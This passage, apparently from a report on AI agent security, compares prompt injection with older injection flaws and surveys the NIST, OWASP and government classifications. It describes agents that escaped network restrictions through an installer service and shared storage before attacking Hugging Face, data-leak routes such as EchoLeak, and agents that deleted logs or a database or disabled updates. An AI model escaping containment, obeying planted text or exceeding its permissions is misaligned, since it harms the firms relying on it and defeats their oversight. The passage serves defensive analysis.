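OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions before they attacked Hugging Face, and a critic could reply that any sufficiently capable agent will do the same, whatever the restrictions. The researchers answer that OpenAI's system did not follow the principles. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the service from which they installed software could make internet requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. That service also had shared storage, which let supposedly separate agents exchange messages.

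This diagnosis fits the known facts but doesn't settle the argument. After any escape, investigators will find some path that nobody had checked, so no incident could count against the principle of complete mediation. The practical question is whether engineers can find all such paths before an agent looking for them does. OpenAI repaired the service in early July, but this did not keep the agents off the internet. The researchers concede that reliable containment is hard to build and check, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

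David C and the systems researchers disagree less than their titles suggest, because he is writing about the model's judgement and they are writing about what it is permitted to do. Both recommend restricting what the assistant can send, and the trading firm can do this without making the assistant any better at recognising a hostile letter. The assistant can still do whatever harm its necessary permissions allow.

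### Telephone tones and office macros

*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, places prompt injection in a longer history of similar attacks. It begins with the American telephone network, which used a 2,600-hertz tone as a control signal on the same line as the conversation. A customer with a suitable whistle could produce the tone, and the network would act on it. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting follow the same pattern. In cross-site scripting, a website displays text from a visitor and the browser runs it as a program.

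These precedents share a cause with prompt injection, but their commands had a fixed form. The telephone signal had one frequency. SQL has a written grammar, so a program can work out exactly which characters might begin a command and make them harmless. But almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a language model. CERT.at knows of no equivalent of the parameterised query for language models and expects filters at a network's edge to fail.

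Engineers could also locate the older flaws. In late 2021 companies rushed to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program that let text from the network run as code. The search was hard, but they knew which program to look for and what a corrected version would change. If the trading firm's assistant acts on a planted sentence, engineers have no equivalent component to replace, because the same parameters produce both the mistake and the assistant's useful answers.

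A fix is also harder to verify in an AI model than in a telephone network. Once telephone companies had moved control signals off the voice line, an engineer could confirm that a whistle no longer reached the controls. After retraining a model, a developer can only test it on more letters and check how it responds.

The closest precedent may be the macro, a small program inside an office document. Microsoft deliberately let documents carry macros, and attackers used them to infect computers for years. Microsoft eventually switched macros off by default and introduced a document type that cannot contain them. The trading firm could likewise switch off automatic sending. But it can't use a letter's format to tell whether it contains instructions, since letters with and without them are both ordinary prose.

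CERT.at also describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the note "please handle this". The chief executive wanted the email checked, but the secretary did what it demanded. People, like language models, have no equivalent of a parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands, so companies limit what each employee can do alone. CERT.at recommends the same for a language model, which it compares to an enthusiastic intern who should not get all the keys. Unlike employees, the same model is used by many firms, so a letter that fools one firm's AI assistant may also fool others.

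### Where official classifications draw the line

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional classifications (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the conventional categories of availability and integrity, replaces confidentiality with privacy, and adds misuse for generative AI. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, since a planted letter could stop the assistant working, distort its answers or make it leak data. Vassilev and colleagues also observe that defences in this field mostly rest on tests rather than proofs.

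The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database. Other classifications are broader. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, including the NCSC, covers agents that misread their instructions or take harmful shortcuts. One example is an agent that disables security updates because its task is to keep a system running without interruption.

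That guidance calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tells organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider is not in the group allowed to do so. This is the same flaw as in Hardy's compiler, and checking the user's own rights would prevent it. But the six agencies also say that tools and standards for agents are immature, and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Such a broad restriction would be unnecessary if existing frameworks already handled agents well. An assistant that sends contracts and invoices on its own would be hard to reconcile with that restriction.

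OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. The *AI Security Overview* from its AI Exchange groups threats by whether they enter through the model's input, during development, or through conventional weaknesses while the system runs. The overview also warns that "the model is not the system". A company that uses a supplier's model still has to secure its own prompts, retrieved data, permissions and handling of output. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model, as the trading firm did, also shares responsibility for the training.

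The table compares the three departures from conventional security with their closest conventional relatives.

| Departure | Nearest conventional weakness | Conventional remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data shapes behaviour | Malicious code from a supplier | Check the source, review the code, remove the bad part | No line of code corresponds to the behaviour, and tests can miss an unknown trigger |
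| Ordinary language can act as a command | SQL injection | Parameterised queries | The model has to read the untrusted text to do its work |
| Output can set off actions | Confused deputy | Capabilities and least privilege | The right permissions depend on the task, and a permitted action can still be wrong |

### What a vulnerability number covers

Public vulnerability databases are better suited to the conventional side of these failures. The CVE system gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own number, so that vendors and customers can refer to the same flaw. EchoLeak and the Claude Code leak (CVE-2025-55284) each received one. In both cases the vendor could block the specific route by which data left the product, which was an image address in EchoLeak and an unchecked command in Claude Code.

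The CVE number does not cover the model's tendency to follow planted text, which would remain after the vendor closed the route. A company could therefore install every listed fix and still be exposed to the next route someone finds. In the GitHub case that Invariant Labs demonstrated, data leaked even though the connector had no faulty part to patch. A count of CVE numbers would miss such cases unless someone chose to register them as product flaws.

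### Practitioners' rankings and recorded incidents

OWASP also publishes ranked lists of risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for language-model applications in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in stored embeddings, and improper handling of output. Prompt injection, excessive agency and poisoning correspond to the three departures in the table. Several others, such as supply chain risks and improper output handling, have close equivalents in conventional software.

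OWASP (2026) tested practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals still found it easier to deceive people, as Proofpoint suggests, or if victims never noticed the attack. Investigators might also record an injection under its result, such as a data leak.

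The practitioners' ranking is also limited as evidence. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list, but does not say in its announcement how many ranked the risks or how it selected them. Some of the project's sponsors sell AI security products. Even a carefully sampled survey would measure security staff's concerns and practices, not how often attacks happen or succeed.

The practitioners' ranking and the incident record agreed more closely on two other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the clearest agreement was on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damage from unexpected or manipulated output when a system has too many functions, permissions or freedoms, so it includes failures with and without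 an attacker.

OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. It extends least privilege to "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide, calls the ten risks unique to autonomous agents and cites the Amazon Q compromise among the incidents behind them. But the attacker compromised that AI tool through an access token with too many permissions, a conventional weakness that least privilege already addresses.
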